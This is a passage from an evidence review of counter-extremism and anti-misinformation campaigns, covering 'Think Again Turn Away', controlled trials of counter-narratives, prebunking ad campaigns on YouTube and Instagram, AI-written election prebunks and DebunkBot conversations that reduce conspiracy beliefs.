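A campaigner can also retell the same events from another point of view, or ignore the extremist story and describe a better way to find purpose. Describing a better way works only if it exists, because a video about belonging can't itself provide friends. Carthy and colleagues add that it is still unclear whether the story, the contradiction or the combination is supposed to produce the effect.

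### "Think Again Turn Away"

The best-known American attempt came from the State Department's Center for Strategic Counterterrorism Communications, which President Obama set up by executive order in September 2011. McFadden lists its guiding principles as "contest the space, redirect the conversation, and confound the adversary". A Digital Outreach Team answered extremists online, at first in languages such as Arabic, Urdu and Somali. In December 2013 the centre launched "Think Again Turn Away" for English speakers at risk of joining groups such as al-Qaeda and Islamic State. The campaign used Twitter, YouTube and Tumblr. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Hearts, Minds, Tweets* (2014) reports that the same small staff ran it on top of their existing work.

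Alberto Fernandez, the diplomat in charge, said he wanted the centre to work "like a war room in a political campaign", with attack ads and opposition research (Anchorage Daily News, *In a propaganda war against Islamic State*, 2015). The centre's most notorious video, "Welcome to ISIS Land", reused Islamic State's own footage of atrocities to persuade recruits that they were not going to Syria for a worthy cause. Other posts focused on the group's Muslim victims. A U.S. Department of State presentation from December 2015 includes a Facebook post asking readers to speak up for women the group had abused.

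The staff also argued in public with jihadist accounts and with anyone else who challenged them. MERIP, which publishes research on the Middle East, collected some of the worst examples. On the question-and-answer site Ask.fm, a user suggested that Western hypocrisy drives radicalisation, citing drone strikes and support for Israel. The staff addressed neither and wrote about lying jihadist propagandists instead. On Twitter, they repeated debunked stories, such as a report that Islamic State had ordered female circumcision, and cited Saudi clerics, whom jihadists despise. They also described a Dutch suicide bomber in Iraq as "another foreigner terrorizing locals", an unfortunate choice of words because their own government had invaded Iraq in 2003.

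In June 2015 Richard Stengel, the under secretary for public diplomacy, wrote in an internal memo that Islamic State's social media strategy had "trumped" American efforts, according to The Washington Times (2015). *Panel Casts Doubt on U.S. Propaganda Efforts Against ISIS* (Miller, 2015) reports that a panel of six outside experts then questioned whether the US government could be a credible voice against the group at all. According to a summary on MacSurfer, a technology news site, the panel included people from Google and Twitter and specifically doubted the value of messages under the State Department's seal. The department did not publish the full findings at the time.

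In 2016 the State Department reorganised the centre as the Global Engagement Center, which was meant to post less in the government's name and give more support to outside partners whom audiences might trust. The 2026 cable telling embassies to recruit local influencers follows the same reasoning.

The posts were public and could be checked, so the complaints about errors and evasions are well founded. There is less evidence about how the posts affected readers. MERIP counted 40 likes on the Ask.fm page, which suggests that few people were paying attention there. It also concluded that the campaign was worse than no messaging at all, but it had no data on what readers went on to believe or do.

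McFadden cites Islamic State's 6,000 new members in June 2014 as a sign that the campaign was falling short. But the group captured Mosul and declared its caliphate that month, so a surge in recruits is unsurprising, and nobody knows how many would have joined without the campaign. Some of the experts McFadden cites argue that the campaign may even have helped Islamic State recruit. This is possible, since a government account that answers an obscure jihadist shows his post to a larger audience, but it is an inference. Stengel and the panel may well have been right about the messenger, but theirs was a professional judgement that they had not shown by experiment.

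The State Department was in no better position to prove success. *Data-Driven Public Diplomacy* (2014), a report by the bipartisan U.S. Advisory Commission on Public Diplomacy, found that spending on research and evaluation was well below the industry standard of 5%. The historian Nicholas Cull, who wrote the preface, says that American public diplomacy has tended to measure output instead of outcomes. During the Cold War, Voice of America counted Soviet jamming of its broadcasts as a sign that its programmes worked. By the same reasoning, the State Department could have counted angry replies from jihadists as a sign that "Think Again Turn Away" worked.

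### Controlled experiments, mostly on students

Carthy and colleagues looked for studies that compared people who received a counter-narrative with people who didn't, or compared the same people before and after receiving one. They screened 2,063 records and found 19 studies that qualified, 12 of them randomised. Fourteen of the 19 took place in universities or high schools, and ten were in North America.

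Few participants were close to joining a violent group. In most of the studies, the "extremist" story was an ordinary prejudice against another nation, religion or ethnic group. American students watched a news clip of Muslims volunteering at Christmas. Romanians read favourable descriptions of Hungarians. In three trials, researchers showed a film about unarmed Palestinian protest to people who tended to see Palestinians as violent. Carthy and colleagues count these prejudices as risk factors because earlier research links them to extremist beliefs, but most prejudiced people never become terrorists.

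Across the 11 randomised trials with usable data, counter-narratives reduced the risk factors by 0.38 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.52. That is about the size of the shift from one overt chatbot conversation about basic income. The results by technique were as follows, with negative numbers meaning an improvement:

| Technique | Trials | Average change (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
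|---|---|---|---|
| Positive examples that contradict a stereotype | 6 | −0.40 | −0.70 to −0.11 |
| A different account of the same events | 3 | −0.39 | −0.53 to −0.26 |
| Inoculation before a conspiracy film | 1 | −0.57 | −0.87 to −0.28 |
| Persuasion through a sympathetic character | 1 | +0.08 | −0.39 to +0.55 |

These results do not support ranking the four techniques. The differences between them were not statistically significant, and the evidence for two of them comes from a single trial each.

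The seven studies without a randomised control group found almost no effect, with an average change of −0.05 SD. This is a little worrying, because weak designs more often overstate a treatment's effect than understate it. But all seven had a high risk of bias, and four relied mainly on persuasion, which also failed in the only randomised trial that tested it.

The effects also depended on what the researchers measured. Counter-narratives reduced the belief that another group threatens one's own group's physical safety or existence by 0.60 SD, and hostility towards other groups by 0.36 SD. Their effect on "symbolic" threat, the sense that the other group has alien values, was unclear. The estimate was an increase of 0.34 SD, but the interval ran from a decrease of 1.16 to an increase of 1.85.

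Much of that uncertainty comes from two similar trials with opposite results. Bilewicz and Jaworska had Israeli high school pupils read about Poles who rescued Jews during the Holocaust and hear such a rescuer speak. Afterwards, the pupils saw themselves as more similar to Poles, by 0.51 SD. Riles and colleagues showed Americans film and television clips in which Muslim characters help their neighbours, and measured stigma towards Muslims rose by 1.68 SD, a very large effect.

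Carthy and colleagues suspect that the successful trial worked because people met a real person, in which case the counter-narrative may not have caused the effect. The stigma questions may also have affected the results. One asked whether "most people would think less of a Muslim", so the clips might have made viewers more aware of other people's prejudice without making them more prejudiced.

Only three studies measured anything even loosely related to violence, and none found an improvement. Carthy and colleagues call this evidence discouraging but too sparse to be conclusive. One study measured Americans' support for military action in Muslim countries. The other two measured how far Germans agreed with extremist statements at the outset, after propaganda videos, and again after counter-narrative videos. Participants could probably tell what the researchers were after, since they answered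 the same questions three times. None of the studies measured whether participants intended to hurt anybody, so they provide very little evidence on whether a counter-narrative can stop someone who does.

### Evaluations of live campaigns

Treacy and colleagues reviewed 30 evaluations of campaigns that real audiences could see. They rated 21 as low quality, eight as moderate and one as high. They judged that the conclusions of 14 evaluations went beyond their results or didn't match them. Only three evaluations directly measured whether attitudes to extremism changed. Two found no significant difference, and the third found changes in both directions.

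The one high-quality evaluation was Bilali's trial of a radio drama in West Africa, which randomly assigned whole communities to hear it or not. Afterwards, 63.3% of the listeners said they would work with the police against extremism, compared with 57.8% of the control group. Listeners were also slightly less likely to justify violence (an average score of 1.42, compared with 1.47). Their views on extremism itself didn't change. People probably knew which group they were in, and the way they listened was somewhat artificial, so a drama on ordinary radio might have less effect.

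Bélanger and colleagues ran a trial of messages aimed at Sunni Muslims. Compared with the control group, one group that received the messages scored slightly lower on support for Islamist extremism, and another scored slightly higher.

In two further trials, in Indonesia and Nigeria, researchers encouraged randomly chosen people to follow a campaign. Most outcomes didn't change. In Indonesia, attitudes toward separate communities and toward judging people by their appearance moved in the wrong direction. In Nigeria, listeners came to think it more important to be a role model, but they felt no more sympathy for victims of violence. When researchers test many outcomes, a few will usually change by chance, so none of these isolated results is strong evidence of an effect.

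Treacy and colleagues conclude that there "may be some merit" in such campaigns, perhaps alongside more offline work. In a later summary, the same three researchers, also cited as Reed and colleagues, say they worded this cautiously because the evidence for effectiveness is so limited. They also found that 16 of the 25 campaigns reported no theory or guideline behind their design. Only two used a "theory of change", an account of how the messages were supposed to produce the result. Evaluators need such an account to tell where a failed campaign went wrong.

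### Two charity projects, in numbers

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's pilot shows what a typical evaluation can and can't establish. In *The Impact of Counter-Narratives*, Silverman, Stewart and colleagues (2016) followed three campaigns for a year. Average Mohamed was a cartoon series for young Somali-Americans, ExitUSA was for people in the American far right, and Harakat-ut-Taleem was for young Pakistanis whom the Taliban might recruit. Together they drew 378,694 views and 484 comments, about one comment per 780 views.

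The evaluators classed 66% of the 305 comments on Average Mohamed as supportive, compared with 32% of the 139 on ExitUSA. Average Mohamed was not necessarily the better campaign, because ExitUSA's critics may have included the people it wanted to reach, while Average Mohamed may have pleased viewers who already agreed with it. The evaluators also counted tagging a friend as support, though some commenters may have done it as a joke. Carthy and colleagues left this evaluation out of their review because it measured how much people liked the videos, not whether their attitudes changed.

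Seven of the 30 evaluations concern one project, Breaking the ISIS Brand, which filmed defectors from Islamic State. One of its videos got nearly 1.7 million views in 24 days, but only 266,857 of those came from someone clicking to play it, and the average viewer saw about 8% of the video. The project was meant to reach Sunni Muslims, but most of the 338 comments came from Shia Muslims, who were very unlikely to join Islamic State because it regards them as enemies.

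In another of the project's studies, 64% of viewers said that a video had changed their feelings about Islamic State. The researchers hadn't asked about those feelings beforehand, so they couldn't check whether they had changed. In a small later study, they used questionnaires before and after, and the answers didn't change significantly. The evaluators still described the video as effective protection against recruitment. That might be true, but the study couldn't show it, because none of the participants found terrorist groups appealing in the first place.

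### The missing review of government campaigns

A third review should eventually fill part of the gap. *Government-Led Communication Campaigns for Reducing Violent Extremism* (Hassan, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues, 2025) is a plan to collect evaluations of campaigns that governments openly lead, such as the FBI's "Don't Be a Puppet" and France's "Stop Djihadisme". Only the plan, published in April 2025, appears to be out so far. A separate team has published a plan for another review, on false information and extremism, titled *Interventions Targeting Misinformation, Disinformation and Malinformation for Reducing and Countering Violent Extremism* (Moreira de Carvalho, Ramos and colleagues, 2026).

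Hassan and colleagues will look for changes in violent behaviour, which the existing reviews could not report, and for harms such as extra publicity for extremist groups. They point to reviews of campaigns against drink-driving, drug use and smoking, which found some improvements in behaviour but also some harmful effects. The results depended partly on whether other measures accompanied the campaigns. A warning about drink-driving is presumably more convincing when drivers expect the police to stop them, but the equivalent measure for a video about the caliphate is less obvious.

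The review will exclude one-to-one contact, messages tailored to individuals, and campaigns in which the government hides its role, as in some of the work of RICU, a communications unit in the British Home Office. Even once published, it will therefore cover overt mass campaigns and not directly address chatbots or covert agents.

### Which failures better writing could fix

Some of the failures were in wording, which a language model could probably help with. Silverman and colleagues found that viewers persistently misunderstood ExitUSA's videos, and one of the two messages in the Indonesian trial confused people. A model could test drafts on simulated readers, though campaigners would still need to check them with real ones. The Harakat-ut-Taleem evaluation had no Urdu speaker, even though the campaign was in Pakistan. Translation software could now partly remedy that. A model with access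 to reliable sources might also have caught the debunked stories that the State Department repeated.

Other failures of craft involved sound more than words. Treacy and colleagues describe a study in which Bean and Edgar compared the sound of State Department and Islamic State videos and called the American ones "simplistic and sonically sterile". AI can produce music and video too, but Bean and Edgar didn't test whether better sound would have changed anyone's mind.

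We can't estimate from past campaigns how much better writing would achieve, because campaigners rarely tested different wordings with the same messenger and audience and then measured attitudes. One trial suggests that persuading people that a message is right may be easier than changing what they think of the group it attacks. In that trial, by Bélanger and colleagues, people who received the messages agreed with them more than the control group did, but this agreement had no significant link to their views on extremism. However, many past campaigns were amateurish, so their poor results don't show that a good one would fail.

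Better writing doesn't overcome distrust of the messenger. In five of the studies that Treacy and colleagues reviewed, viewers expressed anger or mistrust towards a campaign's sponsors or channels. The clearest case is "Say No to Terror", a campaign in the Middle East with no named sponsor. About 60% of its 281 YouTube comments were negative, and many of these attacked whoever was behind it or accused it of confusing Islam with terrorism. It also inspired 359 parody videos, which drew nearly 400,000 views. Commenters aren't typical viewers, but a more eloquent script probably wouldn't have satisfied people who wanted to know who was paying for the campaign.

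AI might also change who people see as the messenger. A person talking to a chatbot may judge the chatbot, or the company that runs it, more than the organisation that wrote its instructions. None of the campaigns here tested this.

Better writing also doesn't help a campaign reach the right audience. Many of these campaigns seem to have reached people who already opposed extremist violence, and an AI that writes for such campaigns will give those people better arguments for a view they already hold. Getting close to the right audience can also be risky. Schmitt and colleagues found that YouTube's recommendations could take a viewer from a counter-narrative video to extremist content within two clicks, because both used similar keywords. They tested this with a blank profile, so an ordinary user might see different recommendations.

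Grievances are the hardest case. A language model could have given the Ask.fm user a much better answer about drone strikes, one that was polite and accurate and admitted what was true. But the strikes would have continued, and the answer would still have come from the government carrying them out.

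## Prebunking before people meet a false claim

A counter-narrative usually reaches people after the story it opposes, when some already believe that story. Corrections also come late, and people often keep relying on a false claim in their reasoning even after accepting that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. This effect is a large part of the case for prebunking.

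### Inoculation theory

Most prebunking is based on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened pathogen so that it can fight off the real one later. McGuire thought that hearing a weakened version of a misleading argument could similarly prepare people to resist the full version.

An inoculation message has three parts. The forewarning tells people that someone may soon try to mislead them, since people who see no threat have little reason to prepare. The weakened dose is an example of the misleading message that is too feeble or silly to convince anyone. The refutation explains what is wrong with the example, so that people can answer the real thing when they meet it. One video explains false dichotomies, in which a speaker pretends there are only two options. Its weakened dose is a line from Star Wars, "Only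 a Sith deals in absolutes", according to University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation*. The makers chose jokes and fiction so that viewers wouldn't feel their politics were under attack.

Early researchers prepared people for arguments against one particular belief. A campaigner who prebunks a single claim this way has to know which rumour is coming and what the truth is. Later researchers prepared people for techniques that many false claims share, such as scapegoating or emotionally loaded language. A video about scapegoating could help people resist rumours that nobody has invented yet, and its makers don't have to rule on disputed facts.

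The drawback is that a message can use a suspect technique and still be true. An accurate report of a massacre will upset people, and a calm article full of statistics can be false. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) accept that emotionally charged content isn't always fallacious, but reply that a communicator can present the same facts without exploiting people's feelings, and that inoculation only makes people more aware of the attempt to exploit them.

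It is unclear which approach works better. *Testing the Efficacy of Attitudinal Inoculation Videos to Enhance COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance* compared vaccine videos that refuted false facts, exposed rhetorical tricks or did both. All three helped and their effects did not differ significantly, but the scripts may have been too similar for viewers to tell apart. In another variant, "active" inoculation, people practise the tricks themselves. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* gives the example of *Bad News*, a browser game whose players pose as fake news creators and learn six common tricks.

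The average benefit of prebunking is modest. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, which found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable information by 0.20 SD. Most studies of inoculation are laboratory experiments.

### The YouTube ads of 2022

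Later campaigns build on *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022). The researchers made five 90-second videos, each about one manipulation technique, and tested them on 6,464 Americans in six randomised trials. Participants watched either one of the videos or a clip about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. For each post, they saw at random either a manipulative version or a neutral one on the same subject.

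The videos improved people's ability to recognise the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 SD. The gains were smaller for judging how trustworthy the posts were (0.10 to 0.44 SD) and deciding whether to share them (0.10 to 0.34 SD). It seems easier to teach people to recognise a manipulation technique than to change how they respond to it.

The team then ran two of the videos as YouTube ads aimed at American adults who had recently watched a video about politics or news. YouTube showed the ads to about 5.4 million people, of whom 967,347 watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, a random 30% of those viewers received a single question asking which technique, if any, a headline used. The team collected 11,432 answers from viewers and 11,200 from similar users who hadn't seen the ads.

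Viewers did better by about 5% on average, and van der Linden and colleagues later gave the range as 5 to 10%. The average was just short of the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be worthwhile. The video on false dichotomies reached that threshold, but the one on emotional language did not.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the laboratory trials. The viewers had chosen not to skip the ad, while the control group hadn't faced that choice. Every headline in the quiz used a manipulation technique, so people who had become suspicious of everything would probably have scored better too. The researchers measured whether people could name a technique, not whether they believed the headline. They also couldn't see what anyone went on to watch or share, because YouTube doesn't release that data.

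### The Instagram study

Van der Linden and colleagues tested the method on Instagram in February 2025 with a 19-second ad about emotional manipulation. The ad used a fake headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer" as the weakened dose of manipulation. Google's Jigsaw funded the study, and three of the five authors work for Reality Team, the American non-profit that helped design the campaign.

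The ad reached 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. About 12% of them (45,285 people) watched at least half of it, and the researchers polled only those people. Instagram doesn't let advertisers assign users to groups at random, so the campaign withheld the ad from users born in April, July or October and used them as the control group.

In each group, 403 people answered a poll question about whether a made-up headline was an example of fearmongering or a false dilemma. Of those who had watched the ad, 60% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38% of the control group. This 21-percentage-point gap is about four times the average gain on YouTube.

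With two options, however, random guessing would give 50%. The control group scored below that, and the viewers scored only ten points above it. Something about the question evidently drew people towards the wrong answer, perhaps because many of them didn't know what a false dilemma is. The ad may have taught viewers to recognise fearmongering as a label, which is useful but doesn't show that a frightening headline would now affect them less.

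The way the researchers chose the groups is a bigger problem. Willingness to watch half of an ad about manipulation may well be related to skill at spotting manipulation, whereas birth month probably isn't. The control group didn't have to meet any such viewing requirement. The viewers were also about two and a half times as likely to answer the poll when it appeared (0.85% against 0.34%). A better control group would have watched half of an unrelated ad. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge the self-selection and note that designs like theirs often represent a "best case".

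Suppose that the ad did cause the whole gap. Averaged over everyone it reached, and assuming that it did nothing for people who watched less than half, the gain would be:

**0.12 × 21 ≈ 2.5 percentage points**

The study's only behavioural measure was a link to learn more about inoculation. The viewers' group clicked on it in 0.31% of showings and the control group in 0.11%. This comparison has the same weakness, because people who had already watched most of one ad on the subject were more likely to want to learn more.

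### The campaign before the 2024 European elections

From 15 May to 19 June 2024, Moonshot, Google and Jigsaw ran what they believe is the largest prebunking campaign so far. Its three animated videos were about scapegoating, discrediting opponents and taking information out of context. The main ads ran in France, Germany, Italy, Belgium and Poland on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and targeted people aged 45 and over. In Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe*, the organisers say that they reached over 120 million people and that at least 1.5 million viewers became better at recognising manipulation.

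The audiences that Moonshot lists for the three videos add up to about 124 million, so the total may count the same person up to three times. Moonshot estimated the 1.5 million from a YouTube survey in four countries, which asked viewers one question about the technique within 48 hours of seeing a video. On average, they did 1.53% better than people who hadn't seen it. Moonshot multiplied each video's gain by the number of people it had reached and added up the results.

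This assumes that people who answer a survey on YouTube are typical of everyone who saw the ad. The number who answered is also unclear, because Moonshot describes the same 304,565 people both as invited to the survey and as participants in it. Results also varied by country. The discrediting video had no effect in Germany, and neither the discrediting video nor the scapegoating video had an effect in Poland.

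Biddlestone and colleagues, some of whom work for Moonshot or Jigsaw, ran a more careful test about three months after the elections. They surveyed 19,735 people aged 45 and over in 12 EU countries and randomly assigned them to watch either one of the campaign's videos or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. Participants then judged up to 18 statements and headlines, some manipulative and some neutral.

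The 50-second videos made people better at telling whether an item used the technique, by 0.20 to 0.38 SD. They had a smaller effect on how manipulative people rated the items, 0.08 to 0.12 SD, which widened the gap between manipulative and neutral items by roughly 0.15 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The videos also slightly improved people's stated willingness to share the right items, by 0.07 SD for scapegoating. Shorter, 20-second versions also taught people to identify the techniques, but only one of the three improved their ratings. People also mislabelled neutral items more often after watching, which is relevant to whether the videos make people more distrustful in general.

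The long scapegoating video improved recognition among people with a middling or high level of education, but not significantly among those with less, who might need the lesson most. It also had no significant effect on recognition in the more eastern countries, which Moonshot attributes to people there already being better at spotting scapegoating.

The researchers excluded 7,792 people who failed attention checks, which an advertiser can't do. To compare the survey with the live campaign, Moonshot divided the laboratory gains by six and got 1.61%, close to the 1.53% measured on YouTube. The divisor comes partly from the 2022 YouTube study, which used the same kind of video and survey, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, if the divisor is about right, a campaigner should expect about one-sixth of the gain measured in a laboratory trial.

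None of these studies on YouTube, on Instagram or in the 12 countries measured whether people later believed or shared fewer false claims. The two field studies on Twitter tracked what people posted and found no detectable change.

### How long prebunking lasts

Biddlestone and colleagues asked people in the video groups whether they remembered seeing the video, or another from the same campaign, online in the previous three months. Only about 3% said yes, although more than 60% of the whole sample lived in countries where the main ads had run. This matters because how long prebunking lasts appears to depend on memory.

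In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) showed people a prebunking video and tested some of them straight afterwards by asking them to evaluate social media posts. Two days later, those who had taken the test were still 0.42 SD better than a control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones, while those who had only watched the video were no better (0.01 SD). A second experiment, using a game instead of the video, gave very similar results and suggested that the test works by strengthening people's memory of the lesson.

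*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports more optimistic results. In five experiments with 11,759 people, it found that prebunking texts and videos can remain effective for a month, while the effect of games fades faster. According to Faunalytics' summary, *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, the loss was steepest in the first few days, and the people who remembered the most also resisted manipulation best. A 30-second video worked as well as one of nearly two minutes.

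Van der Linden and colleagues polled Instagram users again in July 2025, five months after the ad. Of those who had watched it, 66% answered correctly, compared with 44% of the control group, a gap no smaller than in the first poll.

| Study | Time since the video | Test straight after the video? | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, YouTube | Median of 18 hours | No | About 5% |
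| Moonshot, YouTube | Up to 48 hours | No | 1.53% |
| Capewell and colleagues, experiment | 48 hours | No | 0.01 SD |
| Capewell and colleagues, experiment | 48 hours | Yes | 0.42 SD |
| van der Linden and colleagues, Instagram | 1 to 10 days | No | 21 points |
| van der Linden and colleagues, Instagram | 5 months | Not for most | 22 points |

The Instagram result is unusual because a shorter video produced a larger gain after a longer delay. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a short message about a single technique is easier to remember, and earlier research on memory supports this. Participants also had an easier task, choosing between two labels for one headline rather than judging a series of posts. People might retain that skill even after losing the harder one.

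If the same people answered both polls, the first may also have acted as the kind of test that Capewell and colleagues found so effective. The researchers think this overlap is unlikely because they polled so many people. But fewer than one in a hundred answered, and someone who answers one Instagram poll is presumably more likely than most to answer another.

Selection seems the simplest explanation for why the gap didn't shrink. If people who watch half of an ad about manipulation were already better at this question, they would still be better five months later, whatever they had forgotten. A real effect should have faded somewhat. The summary of the 2025 experiments describes the decline as exponential, which means that the effect loses the same fraction of its remaining size in each period. Even if it took a whole month to halve, it would halve five times in five months:

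**21 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.7 percentage points**

These explanations can all be partly true, and a trial with a comparable control group would separate them. Until someone runs one, a campaign that can't test its viewers should plan for an effect that lasts days or weeks, and repeat the message close to when people will need it. Adding a quiz would help the people who take it, but on Instagram fewer than 1% of those who saw the poll answered it.

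### AI-written prebunks on election rumours

Campaigners can prepare a video about scapegoating years in advance, but they can't write a prebunk of a particular rumour until they know what the rumour is, and they then have to reach people before the rumour does. Writing speed matters much more for this kind of prebunk, which is the kind researchers have used AI to write.

*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024; revised version in *Royal Society Open Science*, 2026) tested the idea on five rumours about American elections. The team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, an article from the right-wing site Breitbart alleging voter fraud, along with facts from a US government website on election security. They asked it for a short article that would inoculate readers against the claim. People with experience of writing prebunks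 read the result, changed the instructions and tried again until they saw nothing left to edit. The model then followed the finished instructions to write about the four other rumours, which were about bloated voter rolls, hacking, faulty voting machines and suspicious shifts in the count after election day.

In August 2024, 4,293 registered voters took part in the experiment. Each was assigned one rumour at random. Some read the prebunk for it and the others read an AI-written article about remote work. Everyone then read a Breitbart article promoting the rumour. On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief rose from 4.89 to 5.32 without the prebunk and fell slightly, from 4.85 to 4.78, with it. The effect of the prebunk is the difference between those two changes:

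**(5.32 − 4.89) − (4.78 − 4.85) = 0.43 + 0.07 = 0.50 points**

That is about 0.23 SD, close to the average in the meta-analysis. Unlike the video studies, this one measured belief in a specific false claim. Nearly all of the benefit came from keeping the Breitbart article from persuading people, rather than from reducing the belief they already held. Among Democrats, belief rose from 2.60 to 3.30 without the prebunk and only from 2.67 to 2.82 with it. Republicans in the control group started at 7.26, so many of them already believed the claim and needed debunking more than prebunking.

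The benefit also depended on how persuasive the false article was. The article on voter rolls raised belief by one point without the prebunk and by 0.05 points with it. The article on shifting counts didn't raise belief on average, and its prebunk made no difference.

A week later, the effect on belief was smaller but still there. The prebunk had also raised confidence in the national count by 0.19 points at first, but by then that gain was no longer significant. Participants had answered questions about the rumours right after reading. If the finding by Capewell and colleagues also applies to text, the effect might have faded faster without those questions.

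Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, reports that once experts had refined the instructions, articles that received further human review worked no better than those that didn't. This is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because the reviewed article was the one on voter fraud, which the team had used to develop the instructions. The comparison is therefore between different rumours as well as different ways of writing. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance, and each rumour had only a fifth of the participants. The study also had no prebunks written entirely by people, so it can't show whether the model writes better or worse than an expert. Its outcomes didn't include the articles' accuracy, so an article containing a mistake would have counted as a success if belief in the rumour fell.

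The same team repeated the exercise with 5,432 voters in the last days before the 2024 election. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports that prebunks written by OpenAI's GPT-4o lowered belief in the assigned rumours by 0.32 points. The effect was 0.20 points when the team surveyed people again after the election. Belief in rumours on a subject the prebunk had not covered fell by nearly half a point, a surprisingly large spillover that was bigger than the effect on the rumours it did cover.

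Most participants received the material from a chatbot, and about one in nine read it as an article. Both formats worked about equally well against the rumours, although the article group was too small to reveal a modest difference. If that result holds up, a campaigner who only wants to refute a known rumour may not need a conversation.

### What faster writing changes

Experts once had to write each prebunk separately, describing the rumour clearly enough for people to recognise it but not so persuasively that they believed it. In Caltech's *Using AI to thwart election misinformation*, Linegar says that AI lets a team "front-load human effort and expertise". Experts write the instructions once, and each new rumour then takes almost no extra work. Linegar's team has released a public tool that drafts prebunks from trusted facts, and it is working with state officials on chatbots that explain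 local election law. This could be a real help to busy election offices with few staff.

For a national campaign, though, writing was never the main expense. The Instagram ad cost $8.25 per thousand showings, regardless of what the script cost. At that rate, its 889,000 showings cost about $7,300, or 16 cents for each person who watched half of it.

Timing is harder still, because a campaigner has to notice a rumour while it is still small, write the prebunk and get it to people who haven't yet heard the claim. AI shortens the writing from days to minutes and may help with monitoring, but the platform still controls delivery. In the experiments, people read the prebunk and then the rumour within the same survey. The experiments didn't test monitoring either, since all five of the original rumours were already well known and had official answers.

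Those answers came from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which published the "Rumor vs. Reality" page on election security. The model could write quickly because officials had already established the facts and put them online. The page is no longer available, and Linegar and colleagues now link to an archived copy.

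## One-to-one conversations with an AI persuader

A prebunk does little for people who already believe a rumour, and they are often the ones a campaign most wants to reach. They are hard to persuade partly because they believe it for different reasons. One person who thinks the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 may be troubled by how the towers fell, and another by what the intelligence agencies knew beforehand. A leaflet about structural steel would address only the first person's doubts.

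In a conversation, a persuader can ask the other person what they think and respond to it. People have always been able to do this, but it takes time, and hardly anyone knows enough to answer whatever a stranger brings up. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford argues that AI persuaders are new because they make talking, the ordinary human way of persuading, available on a large scale, not because they have superhuman skill.

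### The DebunkBot experiment

Many psychologists used to think that evidence could do little to change conspiracy beliefs, because these beliefs meet a need for control, certainty or belonging. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, they tested this on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, using the chatbot now known as DebunkBot.

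Participants first described a theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into a short statement, and participants rated how confident they were that it was true, from 0 to 100. The model then received their explanation, their rating, and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. After three exchanges, which took about eight minutes, participants rated the same statement again. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated subject.

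In the first of two main experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had the debunking conversation than in the control group. Of those who had the conversation, 27.4% ended up on the doubting side of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The average change was large for such a short intervention, but most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. The second experiment found a difference of 12.3 points.

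The conversation worked less well on people who trusted AI or institutions less, and on those who considered the theory important to their understanding of the world. Among people who gave the theory the highest importance rating, belief fell by 5.8 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). A campaign against extremism would probably encounter many people like these.

### Replications and the average effect

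In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated their earlier experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, a larger team (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tried it on theories that were only days old. They recruited people with conspiratorial views about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

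| Trial | Belief discussed | Fall in belief beyond the control group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024, first experiment | A theory of the participant's choice | 16.8 |
| Same paper, second experiment | Same | 12.3 |
| Same paper, less attentive survey panel | Same | 11.0 |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026, GPT-5.2 | Same | 13.1 |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | Attempt to kill Trump | 7.0 |
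| Same paper | Assassination of Kirk | 7.5 |

The simple average of the six results is about 11 points, or 13 for the four trials in which people chose the theory themselves. GPT-5.2 did no better than the 2024 model did in its best trial, although the samples differed.

Costello led all six trials and co-wrote a seventh, *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, which had 955 participants. According to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points in that trial, and belief in other unsupported ideas by about 6, whether or not participants were told they were talking to an AI. More replications by independent teams would be useful.

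Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes a similar experiment in which talking with ChatGPT for five minutes made people less certain of most false or unsupported beliefs, but not of those about the causes of climate change or the safety of Covid-19 vaccines. Both are frequent subjects of counter-messaging. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, belief in conspiracy theories about Covid-19 fell by nearly 12 points.

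### Facts or rapport

A chatbot differs from a leaflet in many ways. It is polite, may seem neutral, and writes a great deal. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues removed such features one at a time to see which mattered.

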